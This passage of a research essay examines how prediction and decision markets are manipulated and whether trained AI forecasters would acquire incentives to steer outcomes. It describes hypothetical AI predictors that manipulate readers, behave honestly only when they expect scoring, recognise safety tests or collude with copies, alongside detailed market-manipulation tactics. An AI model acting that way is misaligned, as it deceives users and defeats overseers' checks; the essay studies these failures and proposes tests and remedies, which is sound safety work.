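More practised traders might manipulate more. The participants earned only about $2.50 each and had only eight rounds to discover the strategy. Teschner and colleagues admit that even they were tempted not to manipulate during their own practice runs, because investors are so used to pushing a price towards what they believe. They also describe the American Civics Exchange, a real exchange that awarded prizes based on prices at a monthly deadline. In its first month, traders moved prices just before the deadline, when nobody had time to respond. The exchange then switched to a random, unannounced closing time.

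### How long a false price lasts

A second trader offers protection only if somebody corrects the price before the decision. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) measured how quickly this happens in real markets. They chose 817 markets on Manifold, which used play money that traders could convert into charitable donations. They bet enough to raise the price by 5 percentage points in a randomly chosen third of the markets and to lower it by 5 points in another third, and they left the rest alone. They then recorded the prices every hour for 30 days, and once more after 60 days.

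The bets opened a 10-point gap between the markets they raised and those they lowered. The gap was about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days, and 5.6 after 60 days. Other traders pushed prices partway back, but most of the first month's correction came in the first week.

Markets with more traders recovered faster. In a week, prices moved 33% of the way back in markets with at least the median number of traders, and 17% in the others. Prices also recovered more when the forecasting site Metaculus had the same question (47%) than when it didn't (23%), although the evidence for this difference is weaker. Rasooly and Rozzi explain the pattern partly by suggesting that traders who have no other estimate may treat the false price as information and change their own beliefs.

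They repeated the experiment in 110 markets where traders could exchange the currency for dollars, this time moving prices by 4 points. The gap again shrank but was still there six days later. These bets cost an average of $15.72 each.

A distortion of this size could easily change a decision. Suppose someone raises the price of the worse option by 5 points and lowers the price of the better one by 5, and the decision maker compares them a week later. If prices recover at the average rate, the decision maker would pick the worse option whenever the better one's true lead was less than about 7 points.

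However, the sample favours markets that are easy to move. Rasooly and Rozzi's main experiment excluded any market that would have cost more than about $2 to shift by 5 points, and the average market had only 27 traders. Large, liquid markets might behave differently. In the agent-based simulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026), a biased trader with a large budget shifted prices only temporarily, but the shift lasted longer when other traders followed the crowd or learned slowly.

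The field experiment shows that false prices can persist, but not that traders choose to create them, because the researchers placed the bets. Most of these markets would also pay out regardless of any decision. In a decision market, traders earn little by correcting the price of an option that will probably be rejected, so false prices may last longer there.

### Moving the outcome itself

The clearest evidence that traders steer outcomes comes from contracts on the price of Bitcoin. In February 2026 the betting site Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin ends a five-minute interval at or above its starting price, and nothing otherwise. Someone who holds the contract can buy Bitcoin just before the interval ends to try to raise its price to at least the starting price.

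In *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Dai, Jia and Yu (2026) compared trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, before and after the contract's launch. Afterward, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each interval rose by about 50% relative to the rest of the interval. This increase was almost four times as large when the contract was close to even odds, which is when a small price change is most likely to change the result. In those intervals, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within ten seconds, as one would expect if the buyers had no news about Bitcoin's value.

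They then labelled the tenth of intervals with the most lopsided final trading (1,613 of about 16,000) as manipulated. Results that the contract gave at least a 90% chance normally failed to happen 1% of the time, but this rose to 34% when the final burst of trading went against them.

A large burst of trading can overturn a bet whatever the traders' motive, so this comparison alone doesn't prove intent. Dealers who had sold the contracts may have been innocently buying Bitcoin to hedge their risk. But Dai and colleagues point out that a dealer has little left to hedge when a contract is nearly decided, and that a dealer's exposure builds up gradually, while the Bitcoin trades arrived in the last few seconds.

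Changes to the contract provide stronger evidence. In a 15-minute version, which leaves more time for ordinary trading to settle the result, the final imbalance rose by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. In August 2026 Polymarket began settling on an average price, and from 14 August that average covered the last 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds then moved the settlement price by only a sixth as much. Before the change, the final jump was about 3.3 times as large when the odds were nearly even, but afterwards there was no detectable difference, which suggests that traders stopped pushing where it was no longer profitable.

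The profits are weaker evidence of manipulation than the trading patterns. Dai and colleagues identified 821 accounts, out of about 243,000, that together made $8.2 million in the manipulated intervals over two months and roughly broke even in the others. But they chose these accounts because each had made at least $2,000 in the manipulated intervals. A group of lucky traders chosen the same way would also show large profits in those intervals and roughly none in the others. The same problem affects a later comparison, in which 921 accounts chosen for their earlier profits went from making $7.4 million in manipulated intervals to making $8,000 after the settlement change.

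These contracts always pay out, so the traders weren't influencing whether the contracts would be scored. They also changed the outcome by buying Bitcoin rather than by stating a forecast. If Polymarket had settled only one contract in a hundred, chosen at random after the interval ended, a manipulator would have paid to move the price every time but collected on only 1% of the contracts. Multiplying the payouts by 100 would have restored the incentive.

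### When an organisation follows the market

The replication market for social science experiments described earlier is a rare real example. Its organisers promised to repeat every study in the top and bottom price groups, but only two of the 17 in the middle. This kind of rule rewards exaggeration unless the payments are weighted. Suppose a study's price is 50%, a trader believes the right figure is 70%, and studies need a price of 80% to reach the top group. Under the quadratic rule, moving the price to 70% earns the trader an average of 0.04 if the study is repeated, but the chance of that is only 2 in 17, so the move is worth about 0.005. Pushing the price to 80% ensures the study is repeated and earns an average of 0.03.

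The prices in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market* were still informative, but we can't tell how much traders exaggerated without comparing them to prices in a similar market with a different selection rule.

Organisations that let markets decide how to spend money face a further problem, because people who propose spending can also trade. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, an online post from 2026, considers organisations that issue tradable tokens and approve a proposal if the market expects it to raise the token's price by at least 2%. In one example, a consultant asks for $1 million for unnecessary work. Tokens would be worth $0.98 if the proposal passed and $1.00 if it failed, so the consultant has to keep the price conditional on passing at $1.02, overpaying by 4 cents a token. If other traders sell 10 million tokens at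 that price and the proposal passes, the consultant loses $400,000 on the tokens but gains $1 million. If it fails, the market cancels the purchases and the consultant loses almost nothing.

In another of the post's examples, a supplier steers the outcome by asking for an overpriced contract and threatening to withdraw its services if the organisation refuses. The threat lowers the token's expected value after a rejection from $1.00 to $0.965. The expected value after approval is $0.99, so the proposal now passes, although every price is accurate. Neither random decisions nor weighted payments would help, because the threat actually makes rejection worse.

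A commenter replied that the danger is probably more theoretical than practical. They argued that approving one exploitative proposal would lead traders to expect more, so the token's price would fall by much more than the first one cost. In the commenter's real example, someone asked an organisation to hire them at above the market rate. The proposal might have cost the organisation 1% or 2% of its value, but the commenter would have valued the token 5% to 10% lower if it had passed. The post's author countered that the organisation would still judge each later proposal by the same 2% rule. Neither offered trading records to settle the matter.

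In a laboratory experiment, Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) found that managers made too little use of market prices when manipulators were present. The mere suspicion of manipulation also led managers to choose worse policies, even when nobody was manipulating the market.

### From traders to AI predictors

The urn experiments are the most direct evidence on steering the condition. They show that some people will do it for small sums when they trade alone and the opportunity is clear. Most participants passed up the extra money, but their restraint is little reassurance about a single AI predictor that maximises its expected score, which by definition would not pass up a higher one. Such a predictor would also usually be alone, with nobody paid to correct its reports. Several competing predictors might correct one another, but the experiment with pairs is too imprecise to show how well that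 would work, and the Manifold results suggest that correction can be slow.

The Bitcoin contracts are evidence about steering the outcome. How they apply to an AI predictor depends on what it can do besides forecast. A system that can also trade, send messages or run software could act on the event much as the Bitcoin traders did. If those actions reduced its own reward, rare scoring would discourage them, as it would for the traders. But if the system can influence the event only through its forecast, rare scoring doesn't discourage manipulation, because the reward lost by lying and the reward gained from it shrink together.

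Polymarket's change of settlement rule applies more directly to AI predictors, because it reduced how far last-minute manipulation could move the recorded outcome, whatever the traders' motives or skill. The same precaution would make sense for an AI predictor scored on a price or any other measurement that it could briefly disturb.

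## Would a trained AI system acquire these incentives?

Developers can't directly give a neural network the goal of maximising its expected score. Whether a trained network manipulates people depends on which behaviour each training update reinforces and on how the network behaves in situations that training didn't cover.

### What each update rewards

Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* treats the design as ordinary supervised learning, in which a program compares the system's answer with the recorded outcome and adjusts the system's settings to bring its answer closer to that outcome. The program trains the system only on erased answers, so answers that people read produce no updates. Even if an answer persuades its readers, that effect doesn't make the system more likely to give similar answers.

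The kind of update also matters. In the earlier product example, a public forecast *p* makes the true chance of meeting the sales target 0.3 + 0.5*p*. A supervised update takes the recorded outcome as given, so on average it moves the forecast in proportion to

(0.3 + 0.5*p*) − *p*,

which is zero at the fixed point, 0.6. Reinforcement learning works differently. The system tries out various answers, and the program makes the ones that scored well more likely, whatever the reason for their success. Since the expected score is −0.30 + 0.10*p*, these updates keep pushing the forecast up to 1.0. If the developers score only hidden forecasts, the chance of meeting the target is 50% whatever the forecast, and both methods lead to 0.5.

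Supervised learning on forecasts that people read therefore doesn't reward steering, but it can still produce a self-fulfilling forecast. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes conditions under which repeated retraining settles on forecasts that accurately predict the outcomes they cause. In the earlier newspaper example, the model could settle on forecasting a 90% chance of a bank run.

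A routine step in reinforcement learning can also undo a proper scoring rule. In a popular method called GRPO, the model answers each question several times, and the program compares each score with the group's average. The standard version then divides the difference by how much the group's scores vary. Suppose the answers cluster around 70% for an event that really has a 70% chance. The scores vary about 2.3 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so the division weakens the updates from cases where it doesn't happen relative to those where it does. By a formula that Ye and colleagues derive for large groups, the updates then pull the answers towards about 84%, and they keep pulling upwards as the answers rise.

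Leaving out the division restores the honest target. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the division made the probabilities worse but hardly changed how often the outcome the model rated most likely was correct, so developers who checked only that accuracy would have missed the problem. The division would also cancel inverse-probability weights if every answer in a group had the same weight, because multiplying all the scores by ten also multiplies their variation by ten.

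### How steering could still arise

*Joint Scoring Rules* lists several ways a system might come to steer outcomes even if no training update accounts for a forecast's influence on the outcome. The most direct is search, where the system estimates how several possible forecasts would score and gives the one it expects to score best.

Suppose a system searches this way in the product example, can't tell whether its answer will stay hidden, and values accuracy equally in every case. It expects people to read 99% of its answers, so a report of 1.0 has the highest expected accuracy. Training on erasures would correct this, because a report of 1.0 scores badly when nobody reads it. But training can't correct a search that the developers add afterwards. If they generate 20 forecasts and publish the one that another model predicts will score best after people read it, they restore the incentive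 to manipulate that hiding the answers removed.

Steering can also arise when developers choose between models by their performance. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built small tests for this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. In one, a predictor had to guess two random numbers that each averaged zero. Guessing above 0.5 for one was inaccurate, but it made the other easier to predict in the next round. A predictor trained by gradient descent, the standard method of small step-by-step adjustments, guessed close to zero. The researchers then trained many predictors in parallel and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the predictors often learned to make the inaccurate guess.

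In another test, cooperating lost a learner half a point in the current round but gained it a full point in the next. The learner counted only the current round's points, so it should never have cooperated. Yet in three out of five runs, a learner using Q-learning, a common reinforcement learning method, cooperated 80–90% of the time, without any selection between learners. The learner usually repeated its last action, so its cooperative rounds tended to follow other cooperative rounds and earn the extra point. It therefore credited the current action with a reward that the previous one had earned.

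Suppose a forecasting firm compares two models on product forecasts that people read. One reports 0.5, the honest forecast for a world where nobody reads it, and has an expected penalty of 0.25. The other reports 1.0 and has an expected penalty of 0.20, so the firm keeps the model that steers the outcome. If the firm compared them on hidden forecasts instead, the penalties would be 0.25 and 0.50, and it would keep the honest model. Developers therefore need to use hidden forecasts to choose between models as well as to train them.

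Krueger and colleagues also tried context swapping as a remedy. It moves learners between copies of the environment so that each learner's influence benefits a different one. This nearly eliminated the problem in both small tests, although learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when populations were small and selection was very frequent. It didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where selection between models raised accuracy faster but also changed users' interests more. This extra change appeared only in models that were more than 60% accurate. All of these models were tiny by today's standards. The tests show that selection can bring out steering that doesn't appear under plain training, but not how often this happens in large language models.

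Most later research has had a different aim, which the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes as finding algorithms that work well on the data their own predictions bring about. An algorithm can do this by using its influence over that data, so its success doesn't show that it has no incentive to steer.

Training can also reward a system for how its answers affect later questions. In the comments on Dai's post, one reader imagined a procedure that scrambles all the system's settings whenever it gets a question wrong and changes nothing when it gets one right. Each decision to scramble depends only on the current question, but a system that makes later questions easier is more likely to keep its settings. Dai replied that gradient descent should work against this, because each update favours performance on the current question even at the expense of later ones. The reader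 agreed, but thought the original argument still applied to evolutionary methods.

Ye and colleagues' forecaster shows how a developer might introduce this kind of reward without meaning to. One version forecasts the same event on several dates and keeps notes on its beliefs between them. The researchers reward each forecast only for its own score, but suggest that future work could also reward earlier notes for improving later forecasts. On events that are already settled, this would only encourage better notes. But if people read the forecasts while the event was still open, rewarding early forecasts for improving later ones would also encourage the system to make early forecasts that made the outcome more predictable.

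### Why honesty in unscored cases depends on generalisation

A counterfactual oracle receives zero reward whenever people read its answer, so it has no incentive either to manipulate them or to be honest with them. A system that gave honest answers during erasures and nonsense at all other times would receive the same reward as one that was always honest, even though its users would see only nonsense.

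Christiano argues that if the system can't predict which cases will be scored, it should behave as well in the unscored cases as in the scored ones. This holds on average but gives little protection against rare events. If a system put a manipulative message in one answer out of 10,000 and the firm scored 1% of answers, people would read an average of 99 such messages before the firm scored one.

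Even if the draw is unpredictable, a system can use other clues to tell that an answer won't be scored. An automatic grader can check a predicted stock price but not the answer to "What should our company do next?", so a system could learn that such questions are never scored. If the developers stop training the model and release it, no later answer is scored, and the model may be able to infer this from the date or from how people use it.

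Modern models sometimes act on such clues. Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported since 2025 that their models sometimes recognise safety tests, and that this recognition can make them behave better. It is therefore risky to assume that a model will ignore a difference it can detect. The reports don't suggest that a model could detect an erasure, because the tests often look artificial, whereas a fair lottery held after the answer gives the model nothing to recognise.

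In an Alignment Forum post, Rubi and Johannes describe a similar problem for predictors trained only on past events. Several ways of answering fit such data equally well, because a forecast made in training cannot affect an event that has already happened. A predictor could report its estimated probabilities truthfully, or it could give whichever report has the highest expected score. The two methods differ only once people start reading the forecasts. If there are several fixed points, a score-maximising predictor would choose the one with the most predictable outcome, while a truthful predictor would not favour any of them.

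Rubi and Johannes suggest that training may favour a truthful system because it is simpler than one that maximises its score. Both have to estimate the probabilities, but the score-maximising system also has to work out which report would score highest, and this extra step never improves its score during training. However, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued in a comment on Dai's post that systems that look beyond the current question might be simpler or more natural for training to find. The simplicity argument is also weaker for a language model that has already learned to plan in other tasks, because it doesn't need to learn the extra step from scratch.

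Past events also can't show whether a system will try to make its forecasts come true. Rubi and Johannes compare a system that tries to be accurate when it makes a forecast with one that tries to make sure its forecast turns out to be right. The two behave identically until they get a chance to act between the forecast and the result. The difference matters more for AI agents that can send messages or spend money than for a system that can only report a number.

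### AI forecasters trained on real events

Developers now routinely train language models on forecasting questions, and the models' forecasts are good enough that people have reason to act on them. In *Outcome-based reinforcement learning to predict the future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a fairly small model that matched or beat leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1. The forecasting company Mantic reports in *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (Thinking Machines, 2026) that it trained an open model on about 10,000 settled questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where always answering 50% earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. This put it slightly ahead of the best general-purpose models in the comparison.

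Mantic found that training was more stable with the quadratic score than with the logarithmic one, perhaps because quadratic scores stay within a fixed range. Dividing scores by a small probability would widen that range, which might remove this advantage.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record. The comparison used human forecasts collected in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap easily explained by chance. In the second quarter of 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

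*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and that it is now preparing a new test. An error in a conditional forecast could therefore come from misunderstanding rather than manipulation, and any test for manipulation has to separate the two.

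*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) contains a harmless example of a model learning to affect whether it gets scored. The model was trained to search for evidence and then submit a probability. A forecast earned 1 minus its squared error, and failing to submit one earned 0.55. A forecast of 50% always earns 0.75, so the model could always earn more by submitting. During training, the share of questions on which it submitted a forecast rose from 79% to almost 100%. If not submitting had earned 0.80 instead, an honest model would have done best by not submitting whenever it thought the chance was between about 28% and 72%. Some of the early failures may have been unfinished attempts, but the model did learn to get scored more often when that raised its reward.

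The same project shows that a high ranking doesn't always mean useful forecasts. The trained model's average penalty on 265 later questions was 0.254, narrowly better than Claude Opus 4.5 (0.256) and three other general-purpose models, but always answering 50% would have given 0.250. The market's forecasts had a penalty of 0.189, though the models couldn't see the market price.

Using several AI forecasters may not provide independent checks. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 settled questions. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising result makes every forecaster wrong. But a second model that tends to make the same errors as the first is less likely to reveal them.

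These training projects all use outcomes that the model's practice forecasts couldn't affect. They show that models can learn to forecast from scores, but not whether a model would influence outcomes if it could. No published experiment appears to have trained a modern language model with rare, random scoring and then checked whether it manipulates the people who read its unscored answers.

### An experiment that would test it

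Researchers could run such a test in a simulated world, where they can replay the same situation with the forecast hidden or visible. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute already uses Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, to study causal forecasts, because researchers can reload a saved game and change exactly one thing.

The product example would make a simple first test. The model forecasts whether a product will meet its sales target, and simulated shops place orders after reading the forecast. Before training, researchers should check that forecasts change sales, for example by showing the shops random forecasts. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) develops intervention tests for detecting this kind of influence. The researchers would then use reinforcement learning to train copies of the same model under four conditions, with the same number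 of scored forecasts in each.

| Which forecasts the researchers score | Can a scored forecast affect sales? | What the condition tests |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasts, after the shops read them | Yes | Whether the model can learn to steer at all |
| A random 1%, after the shops read them | Yes | Whether a lottery is enough without hiding |
| A random 1%, hidden from the shops | No | The counterfactual oracle |
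| Forecasts of past sales only | No | Whether the oracle improves on ordinary historical training |

After training, the researchers would ask every model for the chance of success if nobody reads the forecast, and then let the shops read the answer. The correct answer is 50%. An answer near 60% would mean that the model had misread the question and was forecasting what will happen after the shops read its answer, without trying to influence them. A model that had learned to raise its score by influencing the shops would give an answer near 100%. Varying the shops' behaviour from question to question would stop the models from memorising these numbers.

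The hardest test would start with a model that has already learned to steer in the first condition, then retrain it using only hidden forecasts. In one version, the researchers would hint at the lottery's result, for instance by including a phrase in the question that usually appears when the answer will be hidden. If the model then answered 50% with the phrase and 100% without it, it would have learned to be honest only when a score was likely. If it answered 50% either way, its honesty would have carried over to the unscored cases despite the cue.

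Language models can also persuade people with words, so the researchers should let the model explain its forecasts. They could then show the shops explanations from different models alongside the same numerical forecast, and measure whether some explanations change sales more than others. To test whether reward carries over from one case to another, they would need a world that continues from one question to the next, so that an unscored forecast could make a later scored one easier. If every question has a separate world, the unscored forecasts can't affect training.

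Another version of the experiment could test whether models learn to influence their chance of being scored, by making surprising forecasts twice as likely to receive a score. The theory predicts that models will exaggerate when the researchers use ordinary positive scores, and stop when the researchers divide each score by the true probability that the forecast would be scored.

The researchers can see each report directly, so they don't need many questions. If reports vary by about 10 percentage points, 400 questions per condition would usually be enough to detect a 2-point difference. They would need many separate training runs, though, because a method can fail in some runs and not in others, as Q-learning did in Krueger and colleagues' test. If one run in five produced a model that steers, they would need 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one such model.

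The results would support the counterfactual oracle if models in the first condition learned to steer while those trained on hidden forecasts stayed near 50% in every run, including those with the leaked lottery. They would count against it if models trained on hidden forecasts steered when they expected people to read their answers. If the models in the first condition didn't steer, the experiment would provide little evidence about the oracle, because the models might not have been capable of finding the opportunity. And if the models trained only on past sales were just as honest as the oracle, developers would have little reason to hide live forecasts at that level of ability.

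## What other ways are there to obtain honest conditional forecasts?

Scoring predictors only under rare random conditions means losing some usable answers or good decisions. Researchers have also proposed getting honest conditional forecasts by making predictors compete, by rewarding them according to results, or by training them so that the effects of their forecasts never feed back into training.

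### Scoring predictors against each other

Suppose the television network asks two forecasters about shows X and Y instead of one. *Joint Scoring Rules*, a 2024 paper by Rubi Hudson of the University of Toronto, proposes scoring each forecaster relative to the others. If *s* is an ordinary proper scoring rule and *p*ᵢ is forecaster *i*'s forecast for the show that airs, then forecaster *i* receives

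*s*(*p*ᵢ, *o*) − the average of *s*(*p*ⱼ, *o*) over the other forecasters.

These scores always add up to zero, so this is called zero-sum scoring.

A lone forecaster preferred Y, the worse show, because its result was more predictable. With two honest forecasters, airing Y raises both scores equally, so the difference between the scores stays at zero. A forecaster can get ahead only by being more accurate than its rival about whichever show airs.

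The network also needs a rule for when forecasts differ. In Hudson's main version, called "optimistic", the network uses the most favourable forecast it receives for each show. The table shows how this works under the logarithmic rule when the true chance of success is 50% for X and 25% for Y.

| First forecaster reports | Second forecaster reports | Show that airs | First forecaster's expected score |
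|---|---|---|---|
| X 50%, Y 25% (honest) | X 50%, Y 25% (honest) | X | 0 |
| X 20%, Y 25% | X 50%, Y 25% (honest) | X | −0.097 |
| X 50%, Y 60% | X 50%, Y 25% (honest) | Y | −0.110 |
| X 20%, Y 25% | X 20%, Y 25% | Y | 0 |
| X 50%, Y 25% (honest) | X 20%, Y 25% | X | 0.097 |

If both forecasters give X a falsely low forecast, they both score zero and the network airs the wrong show. But either could then gain 0.097 by reporting honestly, so this pair of lies is unstable.

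Hudson's main theorem generalises the example to two or more forecasters with the same information. In every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports where no forecaster could do better by changing only its own, the decision maker takes its preferred action and every forecaster is honest about that action. Othman and Sandholm's result that no symmetric scoring rule works with the max rule doesn't apply here, because it concerns a single forecaster.

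The theorem guarantees less about the actions not taken. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about them, but they usually lose nothing either. Competition, however, rules out some extreme lies. If one forecaster puts Y at 1%, its rival can report 51%, get Y aired and win by about 0.20, because 51% is much less wrong than 1% under the logarithmic rule. By the same reasoning, any forecast for Y below about 8% is unstable. The quadratic rule penalizes extreme errors less, so even a forecast of zero would be stable under it.

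Some decision makers may not want to ignore the less favourable forecasts. Hudson shows that averaging also works with two forecasters if the decision maker's preferences meet a standard consistency condition, which expected-utility maximisers satisfy. Averaging can fail in larger groups. If ten forecasters all put X at 5% and Y at 25%, no single forecaster can get X aired, even by claiming that X is certain to succeed and Y is certain to fail. Five of them acting together could get X aired by each reporting 50% for it, and all five would gain. Another remedy is for the network to occasionally leave a randomly chosen forecaster out of the average.

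A second theorem states that any symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that treats all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, must be zero-sum if it achieves this kind of honesty with a deterministic choice. Roughly, if honest forecasters scored higher when Y aired than when X did, they would have a reason to get Y aired. Hudson concludes that AI developers are very unlikely to create the right incentives by accident.

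### Choosing at random among acceptable actions

Sometimes a decision maker wants honest forecasts for rejected actions too. Hudson gives the example of developers training an AI system to propose plans. The developers can try only one plan at a time, so they have to judge the others by their predicted results.

Inverse-probability weighting gives honest conditional forecasts, but the decision maker must have some chance of taking every action, however bad. Hudson shows that zero-sum scoring lets the decision maker randomise among only the actions it finds acceptable. For example, if the network has a third show that would probably get it sued, it can assign that show zero probability.

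In equilibrium, forecasters are then honest about every action that has some chance of being taken, and the decision maker chooses each action with the same probability as it would if it knew the truth. If all the forecasters made a good show look unacceptable, one of them could report honestly, get the show onto the list and win whenever it aired. The theorem assumes the optimistic rule and a few conditions on how the network randomises. For example, changing the forecast for a show that stays off the list must not change the other shows' chances of being aired.

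The scores need no weights, because honest forecasters expect to tie whichever show airs. In the earlier example, where the network aired the higher-rated show 90% of the time and used no weights, a lone forecaster did best by reporting 27.5% for both shows. Against an honest rival, that report loses about 0.044. But a lie about a show that airs 1% of the time is still penalised only 1% of the time, so an outside interest can outweigh the penalty as easily as under rare scoring.

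### What the competition can't control

Conditional forecasts prevent a forecaster from steering the outcome only if they affect the world solely through the choice of action. Hudson's example is a professor choosing where to have lunch. If the forecasts are about restaurants, the forecaster can still influence what the professor orders, for instance by predicting a disappointing meal so that the professor chooses something cheap. Forecasts about particular dishes leave less room for this, but there are many more dishes than restaurants to compare. Hudson shows that the professor can search a long list by repeatedly comparing one half with the other, which takes ten comparisons for 1,024 dishes.

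Competition also changes the result when people react directly to a forecast. In the product example, announcing *p* makes the chance of meeting the sales target 0.3 + 0.5*p*, and a lone forecaster does best by announcing 100%. Suppose instead that shops respond to the average of two competing forecasts. If one forecaster says 100% and the other says 60%, the true chance is 70%, and the second forecaster's expected score is 0.08 higher under the quadratic rule. If both say 60%, neither can gain by changing its forecast, so they settle on this fixed point. A counterfactual oracle would report 50%, the chance if nobody saw a forecast. With many forecasters, each has little effect on the average, so they could all settle on a harmful fixed point, such as the 90% forecast of a bank run.

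The theorems assume that all the forecasters have the same information. If they don't, a forecaster can profit by steering the decision towards actions it knows more about. Suppose both forecasters put X at 50%, but the first believes Y has a 35% chance and knows the second will report 10%. If both are honest, X airs and they tie. If the first reports just over 50% for Y, Y airs, and the first expects to win by 0.25² − 0.15² = 0.04 under the quadratic rule. The rival's error has the same effect as a wrong price in a decision market.

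Forecasters could also lie together. Their scores add up to zero, so they can't all score higher by colluding, but two identical lies earn the same scores as two honest reports. If both forecasters would benefit from the same decision for some outside reason, the scoring doesn't deter them from lying to bring it about. Two copies of one AI system might not even need to communicate, because if each assumes the other will make the same report, it expects to tie whatever it reports.

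### A small simulation

Hudson tested zero-sum scoring in a simulated world with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. A simulated user with random preferences combined the forecasts using the optimistic rule, then chose an action at random, with better-looking actions more likely to be chosen.

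In ordinary training, the updates don't account for a forecast's effect on the user's choice. Hudson deliberately made them account for it, which gave the predictor a direct incentive to steer the user. Without any remedy, the predictor became the most accurate about the actions the user chose, because it pushed the user towards predictable ones. Its accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. The problem reinforced itself, because the worse the forecast for an action was, the more the updates favoured keeping the user away from it and the less they favoured correcting the forecast.

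One zero-sum version scored the predictor against an identical copy of itself. Another used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, to get two slightly different forecasts from the same model. In both versions, accuracy kept improving for the chosen actions and for all actions together, and the user's results kept improving too.

A further experiment started with a predictor that had already learned to steer. Scoring it against an identical copy reduced the steering about as much as simply removing the forecast's effect on the choice from the updates. This is what the algebra predicts. If *d*ₐ is the chance of action *a*, and *s*ₐ and *s*′ₐ are the expected scores of the predictor and its copy for that action, the update follows the slope of

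Σ *d*ₐ(*s*ₐ − *s*′ₐ).

The part of this slope that comes from changes in *d*ₐ is multiplied by *s*ₐ − *s*′ₐ, which is zero when the forecasts are identical, so only the incentive to be accurate remains.

The dropout version removed the steering faster and more completely, and the user did better. Hudson suspects this is because the user tried a wider range of actions during training. The results changed little with the quadratic rule, with averaged forecasts, or when the user chose only among the better half of the actions.

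The simulation shows that zero-sum scoring can remove an incentive the researcher has built in. It is weaker evidence about language models, which developers don't usually train this way. Dropout also creates only small differences in what the two forecasters know.

### Paying for results

*Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) analyses a method that needs only one expert and no randomness. The expert recommends an action, the decision maker always takes it, and the expert receives a share of the benefit.

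Suppose the network cares only about revenue. The expert names a show and its expected revenue, *m*, in millions of dollars. If the show then earns *y*, the network pays the expert in proportion to

*my* − *m*²/2.

If the show's true expected revenue is *μ*, the expert's expected payment is *μ*²/2 − (*m* − *μ*)²/2. The first term rises with expected revenue, and the second penalises misreporting. An honest expert therefore expects to earn 8 for recommending a show worth $4 million and 4.5 for one worth $3 million, regardless of how predictable each show's revenue is. For a yes-or-no event, the payment is half that of the quadratic rule with a success bonus described earlier.

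Oesterheld and Conitzer interpret the formula as a sale of shares. Each share pays $1 for every unit of benefit, and the price rises as the expert buys more. The expert keeps buying until the next share costs more than it is worth, so the price at which it stops reveals the expected benefit. Owning shares also gives the expert an incentive to help the decision maker choose the best action.

They prove that no payment scheme of this kind can strictly reward honesty about anything else about the result, such as its variance or the chance of a particular outcome. Suppose one show earns either $8 million or nothing with equal probability, and another always earns $4 million. The network values them equally. If the expert earned more for recommending the predictable show, it would still recommend that show when the risky one was worth slightly more, which would be bad advice. So the payment can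 depend only on expected revenue, and an expert who recommends the risky show loses no money by describing it as safe.

The expert can still give an honest forecast of something the decision doesn't affect, such as evidence the decision maker is about to see. This resembles the proxy forecasting described earlier.

With several experts, the same logic rules out short selling, in which an expert profits when the project does badly, because that expert would want the decision maker to choose a bad action. The decision maker also can't copy ordinary prediction markets by paying experts according to how much they changed its mind. It could instead pay each expert according to how useful it expected that expert's information to be before hearing it.

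Dividing the work between experts is one way to learn more about the chosen action. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a case with two experts, neither of whom has to know what the other knows. The first knows the best action, recommends it, and is paid in proportion to the benefit. The second, who can't overrule the recommendation, forecasts its outcome and receives an ordinary quadratic score.

All these payments depend on how much the decision maker values the outcome. If the network pays according to revenue but also cares about its reputation, the expert will recommend shows that raise revenue but harm the network's reputation. Hudson considers this a serious weakness for AI, because people find it hard to specify everything they value. Under zero-sum scoring, the decision maker only has to compare the forecasts and choose.

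The decision maker doesn't need to write down a value for every possible outcome, since it can judge the one that occurs. But this gives the expert a reason to influence its judgment. As Hudson points out, some outcomes could change what the decision maker wants or its ability to report honestly.

An expert who is paid by results can also steer the outcome. Suppose a confident forecast attracts advertisers, so that a show's expected revenue in millions of dollars is 3 + 0.2*m*, where *m* is the announced forecast. The accurate forecast is $3.75 million, but the expert does best by announcing $5 million, which raises expected revenue to $4 million. The network gains revenue from this lie, but its payment scheme gives the expert a stake in the outcome, whereas a counterfactual oracle is scored only on accuracy.

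### Training that ignores consequences

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals in the world. The 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues develops the theory of its predictor. The researchers aim to build a predictor that has no incentive to influence events through its forecasts, so that it doesn't need a reward scheme to cancel that incentive.

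The predictor learns from a fixed set of records in which the designers separate facts, such as measurements and mathematical proofs, from things people have said. If a website claims that the Earth is flat, the designers record as a fact that the website made the claim. The predictor then has to estimate whether the claim is true, instead of learning to imitate people who make it.

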